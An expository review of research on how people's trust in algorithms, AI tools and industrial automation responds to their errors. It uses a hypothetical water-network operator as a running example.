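People can be right to lose confidence in a model after seeing its errors. In Study 1, the control group guessed on average that the model would be within five percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. Participants who had seen only the model's results guessed 28%, which was still too high but closer. In Lee and See's terms, seeing the results had improved their calibration.

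Participants also overestimated themselves. The control group expected to land within five percentiles 37% of the time, and those who had practised with feedback on their own forecasts expected 27%. The true figure was about 14%. So people did learn something from their own errors, although their rated confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of the four studies that tested this. They seem to have learned less from their own errors than from the model's. Comparing group averages, seeing the model's forecasts reduced overestimation of the model by about two thirds, while practising reduced participants' overestimation of themselves by about two fifths.

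This would be enough to explain the choices of people who saw only the model, since they had just learned that it was worse than they expected and had learned nothing similar about themselves. The choices of those who saw both are harder to justify. On average, they thought that the model would be within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they would be 32% of the time, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, and averages can hide a lot of variation. Still, the same tendency appears in the five studies combined, where most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

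Many participants apparently would bet on the machine only if it looked clearly better, and it no longer did after they had seen its errors. If Joan uses the same rule, she will not return to the assistant when its record has only just caught up with hers, so she will avoid it for longer than the running tally predicts.

### Why errors might count more against a machine

One explanation is that people expect near-perfection from machines. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true number was 6. Participants who had seen the model's results expected about 15. The control group also overestimated themselves, but by less, expecting to get about 17 states right when the true number was 2.

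The results rule out a simpler version of this idea, that people choose the human because they think only a human can be perfect. In every group, participants on average rated the model as more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among the Study 3b participants who rated the model as more likely to be perfect, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

Another explanation is that people think only humans learn from mistakes. In all four studies that included the question, participants rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief should have had little effect on their choice, because nobody received feedback during the official forecasts, so there was little to learn from. It would matter more for an operator who works with an assistant for years. If she expects to improve while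 the assistant keeps making the same errors, she has a reason to give up on it early. She would be wrong if engineers are correcting those errors, but she may not know that they are.

People may also think that humans are better than algorithms at spotting exceptions. Participants believed this in the task about MBA students, but in the task about airline passengers they rated humans and the model about equal. Watching the model made participants less likely to use it in both tasks, so the effect doesn't require this belief. The ratings were exploratory, and no study changed the beliefs to see whether choices changed with them.

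Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) give a different account in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between being off by zero and by two feels bigger than the difference between being off by ten and by twelve.

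This makes an inconsistent forecaster attractive. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, which is worse. But if displeasure equals the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 2 units of displeasure every time and the person only about 1.6 on average. Someone who feels this way would choose the person and accept the large errors for the sake of the perfect forecasts.

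Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes experiments in which participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance. They preferred the model with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off. In other experiments it also describes, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. The less predictable the outcome was, the more often they chose their own, although unpredictability limits any forecaster. This held even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

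The idea that people choose a forecaster in the hope of a perfect answer fits tasks where nobody can be right very often, but it fits the 2015 data less well. Participants in Study 3b thought on average that the model had the better chance of a perfect forecast, so a wish for perfection should have made them favour it. On a water network, where one large error can do more harm than many small ones, an assistant with moderate, consistent errors may be more useful than one would expect from its average error.

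People may also compare the algorithm with the wrong standard. Chicago Booth's *Why We Prefer Human Judgment to Algorithms* describes a study in which participants believed the algorithm would outperform them but stuck with their own forecasts after hearing that it usually fell short of their performance goal. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. A water company could make the same mistake by demanding 95% accuracy from an assistant when the decisions it would replace are right 75% of the time.

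If people use the wrong comparison, showing them the right one should help. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) reports an experiment in which guidance on how accurate each kind of forecast was could eliminate the effects of feedback on people's preferences. Participants in the 2015 "both" groups could have worked out a similar comparison, but only by tracking two sets of errors over 10 or 15 forecasts, and Joan would have to track them over hundreds.

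### Experiments in which people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then could revise the estimate. Weight on advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

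In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of other people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. At those averages, someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

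The gap was about the same size when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and slightly smaller when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 and 0.26). Before seeing the attraction results, 119 researchers in the field predicted, on average, that participants would give more weight to the human advice, but participants had given more weight to the algorithm's.

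In another experiment, Logg and colleagues let participants choose an adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues point out that most of the control participants in the 2015 studies had also chosen the model. Nobody in the photograph experiment saw the algorithm err before deciding how far to trust it. The two papers largely agree about people who have no experience of an algorithm's errors, although many other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

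Some evidence counts against the idea that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues mention 1999 work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

In the 2019 paper, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. Laypeople's preference for an algorithm over another person may therefore not extend to Joan, who is an experienced professional and whose alternative to the assistant is her own judgement.

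### Whether aversion is general

Part of the dispute is about the narrow and broad senses of algorithm aversion. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, the narrow sense applies only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option. It is therefore doubtful whether it covers people in the 2015 studies who saw only the model's results, since they had no direct evidence that the model outperformed them.

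The choice of comparison also matters. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, classify experiments by whether people evaluate algorithms, human advisers, their own judgements or some combination of these. Someone who ignores an algorithm in favour of her own view may be averse to algorithms or may ignore everyone's advice. Researchers can tell which only if another group receives the same advice from a person, as in the 2019 experiments.

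In 2024 Logg and Schlund proposed a simpler reconciliation, that people express aversion to algorithms when answering hypothetical questions but rely on them when making real judgements. Some surveys fit the claim about hypothetical questions. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) gave ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries, and strong majorities in every country preferred a human decision maker. But answers to hypothetical questions vary too. In Sunstein and Reisch (2023), *Do People Like Algorithms?*, participants who knew nothing about either option were about equally divided, and a brief account of the data behind the algorithm moved many of them towards it.

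The proposal can't explain the 2015 results. Those participants made real choices for money, and they favoured the model or the human depending on whether they had seen the model's results. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis of advice from generative AI. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises the meta-analysis as finding that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but that the preference fades when they only evaluate it as bystanders.

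A larger meta-analysis, Qin and colleagues' *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its theory is that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. Choosing a pump hardly calls for personal treatment, so by this theory Joan's preference should depend on whether she thinks the assistant is more capable than she is, which it isn't in its first month.

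The average consumer seems to be only slightly averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. It attributes much of the apparent resistance to context and to how researchers study it, and describes attitudes as changing rapidly. This average is weak evidence about experienced staff, who use one system every day and see its mistakes.

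People may neither favor nor distrust advice much because it comes from a familiar chatbot. In Zhang (2023), *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects and could revise their answers after advice from a GPT language model. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly by whether it was attributed to an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", or by whether it was correct. The lack of a significant difference between correct and incorrect advice is more worrying for human review than a general aversion to AI would be, because reviewers are useful only if they treat right and wrong recommendations differently.

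These averages don't show whether early errors cause lasting distrust. Someone can welcome an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it fail, as many participants in Study 1 probably would have. Initial enthusiasm might even make the disappointment greater.

### An algorithm that is worse than its user

In all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies, the model forecast better than the participants, so the results are weak evidence about how people treat an assistant that performs worse than they do. If the model had missed by 32 percentiles and participants by 27, and 77% had again chosen their own forecasts, that choice would have been a sign of good judgement.

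The studies also cannot show whether people who abandon a good model after seeing it err are at least good at avoiding bad ones. To test this, researchers would have to give some participants a better model and others a worse one, then compare how many in each group gave it up. If the proportions were similar, people would be reacting to errors regardless of the model's quality. If far more people gave up the worse model, their distrust would be helping them avoid bad models, even if it sometimes led them to abandon a good one.

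The models in these studies also never improved. Participants saw a fixed model make 10 or 15 forecasts and then chose once whether to rely on it, either for a single forecast or for ten. They couldn't overrule it case by case or adjust its forecasts. The same three researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people choose an algorithm more often if they can modify its forecasts. Joan decides again with every recommendation, and from the second month her assistant is better. The 2015 studies make it plausible that she would be slow to return to it, but they didn't test this, because participants couldn't return to a model after rejecting it.

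## Experiments that vary how often and when an AI tool errs

The 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary the model's errors. To find out which errors make users stop using a model, researchers have to control how many errors each participant sees, when the errors occur and on which tasks. Some recent experiments do this, and one also compares an AI that performs better than its users with one that performs worse.

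### The number of errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then saw new target diagrams, and for each one they could pay to write an instruction and have the tool try it. They earned $0.50 each time the tool produced the right diagram.

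Their bids measured how much they were willing to rely on the tool. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a participant names the most she would pay for an attempt with the tool, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays the price and uses the tool. Otherwise she keeps her money. Her bid determines whether she buys but not the price, so she does best by bidding what the attempt is worth to her. If it is worth 25 cents, a bid of 35 could leave her paying 30, and a bid of 15 would make her miss out at a price of 20.

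| Errors seen in ten attempts | Mean bid | Average winnings per attempt at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, and both decreases were statistically significant. But the bids fell by only 6 cents in total, while the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. Participants may have doubted that their own instructions would work, which would lower every bid. If they expected their instructions to work 60% of the time, for example, they would have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents. The first of these matches the actual bid, but the total drop of 12 cents is twice the actual one. Participants therefore probably also revised their opinion of the tool slowly, as participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

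The results give no sign that trust collapses after a few errors, but they can't show how a first error affects trust because every participant saw at least one.

Anthis and colleagues also had some participants see the tool fail on the simplest diagrams and others see it fail on the most complex. Earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate when it fails at something easy, so the researchers expected lower bids after errors on simple diagrams. The mean bids were $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

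Easy errors lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Easy errors may therefore hurt people's opinion of an assistant more than their use of it, at least among people with no professional stake in the task.

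### Giving up a worse tool

A drop in use is desirable if the tool performs worse than its user. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the tool's performance with the user's, which the 2015 studies did not do.

Its 611 online participants played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed from the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. They received a useful hint for one crop, to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to work out a rule themselves for the other, which they predicted less well. Participants studied 20 past rounds that included the AI's predictions, then made ten practice predictions with feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Ten paid rounds without feedback followed, in which they couldn't see the AI's predictions but could use them in place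 of their own for either crop.

Some participants had an AI that was as accurate as possible on both crops, while others had one that made large extra errors on one of them. On the crop with the hint, participants' own predictions were off by 8 or 9 points on average, compared with about 3 for the accurate AI and about 14 for the faulty one.

When the AI was faulty on that crop, participants who predicted better than it did handed it only 10% to 20% of their predictions, while those who predicted worse handed it about 55%. People mostly stopped using the AI when they were better off without it, so their distrust was largely warranted. On the crop without a hint, participants at every skill level used the faulty AI much less than others used the accurate one, even those it would still have helped. They apparently could not tell how their own predictions compared with the AI's.

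This is encouraging for someone like Joan, who knows her network and can probably tell when an assistant is worse than she is. Recognising a better assistant seems harder. For the crop with the hint, participants handed over only about half of their predictions to an accurate AI, even though it outperformed almost all of them.

### Errors at the start or at the end

Joan's assistant makes most of its errors in the first month, so when the errors occur matters as well as how many there are. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the effect of timing directly. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111, of whom 55 had at least a year of university coursework in entomology and 56 were novices, mostly computing students. All of them reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. A simulated classifier had labelled 19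 of the photographs correctly and 21 wrongly, an accuracy of 47.5%.

Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Nobody told them which labels were correct. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Group | Average of the eight trust ratings | Change during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, correct labels first | Not significantly different from novices | Began high and fell sharply |
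| Experienced, wrong labels first | Significantly lower than every other group | Began low and rose slightly |
| Novices, correct labels first | High | No significant difference from the other novices |
| Novices, wrong labels first | High | No significant difference from the other novices |

Novices could not recognise most of a classifier's errors, so they kept trusting it even though it was wrong more than half the time, and they greatly overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw the errors first trusted it much less on average than those who saw them last.

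Part of that gap would appear even if people gave early errors no special weight. Suppose someone sets her trust to the share of labels that have been right so far. Her eight ratings average about 80% if the correct labels come first, but about 17% if the wrong ones do. Her rating is the same in both orders, 47.5%, only at the end.

Participants' judgments late in the session are therefore better evidence of a lasting first impression. If trust followed this running tally, it should have risen in one group about as much as it fell in the other, but the experienced participants who saw the errors first raised their ratings only slightly. After all 40 photographs, they also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen the errors last. Both findings suggest that early errors had an effect that later successes did not remove. A trust questionnaire at the end provided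 weaker evidence, because the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance.

Participants' comments were consistent with this. In the group that saw correct labels first, 21 of 28 experienced participants wrote that their trust had fallen. In the other group, only eight of 27 wrote that it had risen, although the last 19 labels they saw were all correct. Eleven expressed strong distrust and five wrote that their trust had fallen. One noticed that the system had improved a lot but still distrusted it because its early mistakes were "too scandalous".

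People who could identify many of the insects themselves had good reason to distrust the classifier, because it was wrong more often than right over the whole session and nobody suggested it had been repaired. The experiment shows that early errors can have a lasting effect on people who recognise them, but it does not show that this effect leads people to reject a tool that performs better than they do.

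The order of an AI's errors may not matter even when people can recognise them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 online participants to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a training exercise on eight more, in which they checked the AI's advice and explanations and learned each time whether the advice was right. It was wrong on four of the eight. Some participants saw the wrong advice first, some saw it last and some saw the eight reviews in random order.

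The order had no significant effect on how much participants relied on the AI afterwards. This may be because they had already formed a first impression of it over ten earlier reviews, although the exercise was the first time they learned which advice was right. Eight reviews may also be too few for order to have much effect.

He and colleagues hoped the exercise would teach people when to follow the AI, but participants' accuracy fell from 67% before it to 63% after it. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time, down from 34% before the exercise. Half of the advice in the exercise was wrong, whereas the AI was right 80% of the time, so the exercise made the AI look less accurate than it was and might well have discouraged people from using it. But the changes in accuracy and switching did not differ significantly from those in a control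 group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback, so the exercise may not have caused them. A water company that trains operators on its assistant's worst mistakes should probably also tell them how common those mistakes are.

### Whether trust comes back

For the claim about Joan, how quickly her trust recovers in the second month matters more than how far it falls in the first. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, studied trust over repeated interactions with a system and concluded that first impressions and improvements in accuracy are both important.

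Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, examined what happens when an AI expresses high confidence in a wrong answer. As few as five answers with misleading stated confidence lowered users' trust over multiple later interactions and made the human and the AI less effective together.

The two papers disagree mainly about how much later accuracy can restore trust. Tolmeijer and colleagues treat it as important to how trust develops, while Dhuliawala and colleagues emphasise how long the damage lasts. Both could be right, because trust can stay low for some time while it recovers. Suppose a user sees ten right answers followed by five wrong ones, and estimates the AI's accuracy as the share of answers it has got right so far. Her estimate is 67%, and it takes ten more right answers in a row to raise it to 80%. Her trust would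 stay low after the errors stopped, even though she weighed every answer equally.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that models predicted trust better when they accounted for a user's past interactions, which supports the idea that trust depends on this history as well as on the latest answer. If a new assistant makes a confident error, such as reporting 95% confidence in a leak that turns out to be a faulty sensor, Joan learns that its recommendations can be wrong and that its confidence figures don't help her tell which ones. She may then stop using those figures, even after engineers have corrected them.

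In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would give a four-legged robot another chance after it failed. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with the robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. On each task it first succeeded and then failed, after which it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

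| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Before working with the robot, participants rated their trust at 65.3. After the first failure and apology, 90% said they would give it a similar task again, compared with 63% after the second. Some of those who refused pointed out that it had made two errors in two simple tasks.

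This could happen without the second failure doing more damage than the first. The robot had succeeded once in two attempts when participants first answered and twice in four when they answered again, so its success rate was 50% both times. Even someone who weighed all the attempts equally could change her mind. If Joan began with the same expectation she had of her assistant, as firm as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures, her estimate would be exactly 75% after two attempts and 71% after four. Since she needs at least 75%, she would agree the first time and refuse the second.

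The apology came after every failure, so the experiment can't show how much of the recovery would have happened without it. The detailed ratings suggest the apology mostly improved how participants felt about interacting with the robot. Their ratings of its competence only partly recovered. Some participants with the most negative attitudes to robots said they would rather have immediate action or a clear explanation on a building site. A friendlier message would therefore probably do much less to restore Joan's trust in a leak warning than evidence that the warnings had improved.

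### Errors that spread to other tasks

An assistant on a water network does several jobs and may do some of them well from the start. Erlei and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether people judge an AI separately on each task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The table shows how often participants handed their predictions to an AI that was as accurate as possible on the crop in question. The columns differ only in how well the AI performed on the other crop.

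| Crop and weather | Accurate on the other crop | Faulty on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| With hint, small surprises every round | 46% | 35% |
| With hint, rare large surprises | 52% | 41% |
| Without hint, small surprises every round | 78% | 73% |
| Without hint, rare large surprises | 71% | 82% |

The surprises were random changes in how much water a crop needed, which neither the AI nor the participants could predict. For the crop with the hint, errors elsewhere reduced the use of good predictions by 11 percentage points in both kinds of weather. For the crop without the hint, the rise from 71% to 82% was statistically significant, but the fall from 78% to 73% was not.

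Participants had little need to judge the tool by its performance on another crop, because they had already seen 30 of its predictions for the crop they were deciding about. Some of this carry-over could still be reasonable, since both tasks involved predicting water needs.

Participants' response to rare large surprises is harder to defend. When the AI was faulty on the other crop, they used it less on the crop with the hint, although their estimates of how much more accurate it was than they were on that crop did not change significantly. They did rate the system as a whole as less reliable and less trustworthy. A low opinion of a tool overall can apparently reduce its use even when someone judges fairly accurately how well it does the job at hand. For example, Joan might know that the pump scheduling works and still prefer to do it herself.

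To the researchers' surprise, participants expressed more confidence in the AI's predictions for the crop without a hint when it was bad at the easier crop. The contrast may have made the AI's strength more obvious. Confidence rose in only one of the two kinds of weather, so this is weak evidence that visible failures can raise confidence in a tool. The result does suggest that unrelated errors are less likely to put people off when they have little confidence in their own ability.

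In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict participants' starting expectations for the next one once the analysis included their beliefs about the AI. Two operators who see the same bad leak warnings but form different opinions of them may therefore start with different expectations of the pump scheduling. Biswas and colleagues also mention research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A bad assistant could therefore also make operators reluctant to try its replacement.

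People can still learn where a tool is weak. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that when an AI's stated confidence was misleading for one type of question, users lost trust in its answers to those questions. This is consistent with the irrigation experiment, because distrust can be strongest where the errors occur and still spread to other tasks. If only the leak warnings are unreliable, a company might limit that spread by introducing the pump scheduling first and the warnings later, though none of these experiments tested that strategy.

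### From an hour of use to months of work

Most of these experiments were short. The one on insects took about 20 minutes, the one on hotel reviews took 51 minutes on average, and each session with the robot took 90 to 120 minutes. Joan receives about 100 recommendations a month and works with the same assistant for years, so she sees far more evidence than any of these participants did. That evidence could correct a bad first impression. But over that time she could also get into the habit of ignoring the assistant, and then she would hardly notice the evidence.

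Participants in the insect and hotel experiments also kept seeing the system's output whether or not they trusted it. An operator who stops consulting a system could miss an improvement, so the experiments could understate how long Joan's distrust would last. They could also overstate it, because nobody told participants that engineers had found and fixed a fault, as a company could tell its operators.

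The finding most likely to apply to her is that people use a tool less when it makes more errors. This held in both the diagram and irrigation tasks, which were quite different but both put participants' money at stake. The evidence that early errors matter more than later ones comes mainly from the 55 people with training in entomology. They could recognise the errors, but they only rated their trust and never had to choose between the classifier and their own judgement.

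## Simulator studies of operators with unreliable aids

In simulators of industrial plants and aircraft, people choose repeatedly between automation and their own judgement, and can return to automation they have abandoned. Researchers can therefore see whether people regain trust in the automation after a fault, and whether they start using it again as they do.

### Trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant

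In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray, at the University of Illinois, studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with this simulated plant. It had three automatic controllers, and operators could use each one or do its job by hand. The operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

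The researchers introduced faults that made the plant deliver more or less than the chosen setting. The faults averaged 15%, 20%, 30% or 35% of the setting, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapts Lee and Moray's 1992 model of trust to pilots. With a 20% fault, a setting of 100 would produce about 80 or 120. Some faults were brief and others continued from trial to trial. Lee found that both kinds affected trust over several trials.

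Lee and Moray fitted this equation to the ratings:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.740 × 0.400 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.062 × 0.210 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10. F is a code for the size of the fault, from 1 for 15% to 4 for 35%. P is performance as a percentage of the best possible. t is the current trial, and t−1 is the previous one.

In words, an operator keeps a little over half of her previous trust, loses some if there is a fault now, and gains some depending on how well the plant is performing now. Her previous trust already reflects the previous fault and the previous performance, so the terms for those two cancel part of the effect that carries over.

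The table applies the equation to an invented plant that performs at 80% normally and at 60% during a 35% fault. F is zero when there is no fault.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault lasts five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

Even after five bad trials, about two thirds of the lost trust returns on the first good one. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials to the model did not improve its fit to the data. The operators therefore seem to have judged the plant mostly by its recent behaviour, whereas Joan, who kept a running tally, gave equal weight to her assistant's first and second months. This is evidence against the claim that a bad start causes lasting distrust, at least among people who keep seeing how the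 automation performs.

It isn't strong evidence, though. The equation assumes that a fault lowers trust by as much as its removal raises it, so it can't show whether trust falls faster than it recovers. It also gives a plant that performs perfectly a trust rating of 11.4 out of 10, so it is unreliable at the extremes.

### Faults that do no harm

The equation has separate terms for faults and performance, so a fault reduces trust even if the plant performs as well as before. A 35% fault alone would lower trust by about three points. Muir and Moray (1996) found the same effect in two experiments with a simulated process, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect overall performance.

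Losing trust after a harmless error can be reasonable. Suppose Joan's assistant recommends a pump that is out of service, and the network has enough pressure without it. The mistake does no harm that night, but Joan learns from it that the assistant lacks accurate information about which pumps are working. A company that counts only harmful errors could conclude that the assistant is doing well while operators are losing trust in it.

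Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. In the irrigation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, where one AI predicted the needs of both crops, errors on one crop could lead people to use the AI less on the other. Both results suggest that distrust spreads between functions that people see as parts of the same thing. If Joan's leak warnings and pump scheduling appear under one name in one window, she has more reason to judge them together.

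Muir and Moray reported that trust rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) write in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier study failed to replicate this sequence. That result concerns how trust develops, not whether harmless faults reduce trust.

### When operators switch to manual control

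In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators used the automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The correlation between trust and use was high, whereas Patton and Wickens found a low average correlation across many studies. It may have been higher in these experiments because operators could switch to manual control whenever they wanted.

Lee and Moray's rule for this choice also includes the operator's confidence in herself. She uses automatic control when

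T > S,

where T is her trust in the automation and S is her confidence in her own manual control. In Lee's second experiment, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for between 61% and 86% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The biases matched people's attitudes to automation in general, so two operators with the same trust and the same self-confidence could still make different choices.

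The rule explains how trust can recover without any change in use. Suppose Joan's self-confidence is 7 out of 10 and the bad month lowers her trust in the assistant to 3. After the repair, she regains most of that trust and it rises to 6.5, but she still works by hand because it is still below her self-confidence. A manager who looked only at the usage logs would conclude that her opinion hadn't changed.

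Operators may also be slower to resume using automation than to stop. Victor Riley, a human-factors researcher who commented on Raeth and Reising's work, suggested that a pilot who can do a task manually will switch failed automation off quickly and switch it back on more slowly after it recovers. Raeth and Reising say that his experimental evidence supports this. Automation mainly saves such a pilot effort, as it does Joan on a quiet night, so neither has much reason to hurry back to it.

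In both research programmes, operators also monitored automation more when they trusted it less. This supports the expectation that Joan's wariness will help her catch errors in the bad month.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An operator who doubts an alarm may hesitate to act when it sounds, or keep checking the gauges when it is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer called acting on an alert "compliance" and trusting an alarm's silence "reliance". "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, since operators can also rely on an aid in other ways.

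In principle, false alarms should reduce only operators' compliance with alarms, and misses should reduce only their reliance on silence. If a leak alarm has never missed a leak, its silence is good evidence that there is no leak, however many false alarms it raises.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal article 2007). Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and participants had to report this as quickly as possible. One group had no aid, and the others had a spoken alert. The researchers told those with an unreliable alert which kind of error to expect.

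| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Failures missed by the aid | Average time to report a failure | Average time when a true alert sounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 0.82 s | Not applicable |
| Perfect | 40, all true | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 72, of which 32 false | 0 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8, all true | 32 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Both unreliable aids were right in 60% of trials, but they had different effects. Misses did not reduce compliance, since participants responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as fast as to the perfect aid's. But participants relied less on the miss-prone aid's silence and kept watching the gauge, which let them catch 95% of the failures it missed but made them worse at tracking.

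False alarms made people slow to respond even to true alerts, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alerts. False alarms also seemed to make people rely less on the aid's silence. Even while their aid was silent, they tracked the target worse than people with the perfect aid, although their aid never stayed silent when it should have alerted them.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so damage trust in the aid as a whole. They also suggest that participants may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert, though they doubt this because participants took so long to decide once an alert sounded. But alerts sounded in nine trials out of ten and almost half were false, so getting ready would have made sense. If participants did this, their poorer tracking would reflect preparation for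 the next false alarm more than distrust of the aid when it was silent.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed some of these difficulties. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Both cues were visible and sometimes wrong, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right. With green cues right 90% of the time, people gave them weight when red cues were right 95% of the time, but not when red cues were right only 75% of the time. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how people responded to red ones. Errors of both kinds were equally visible, so false alarms can't have done more damage just because they were easier to see.

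Wiczorek and colleagues also found that participants would have done better by simply following the cues. This was true even for the more accurate cues, so participants gave too little weight to good advice.

False alarms do not always do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while watching for other aircraft on a collision course. One version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and a second made 16 false alarms and four misses. Pilots complied less with the second version, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. The second version had fewer than half as many misses, and the share of its alerts that were true was only slightly lower, at 72% rather than 78%. By comparison, only 56% of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone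 aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues were true.

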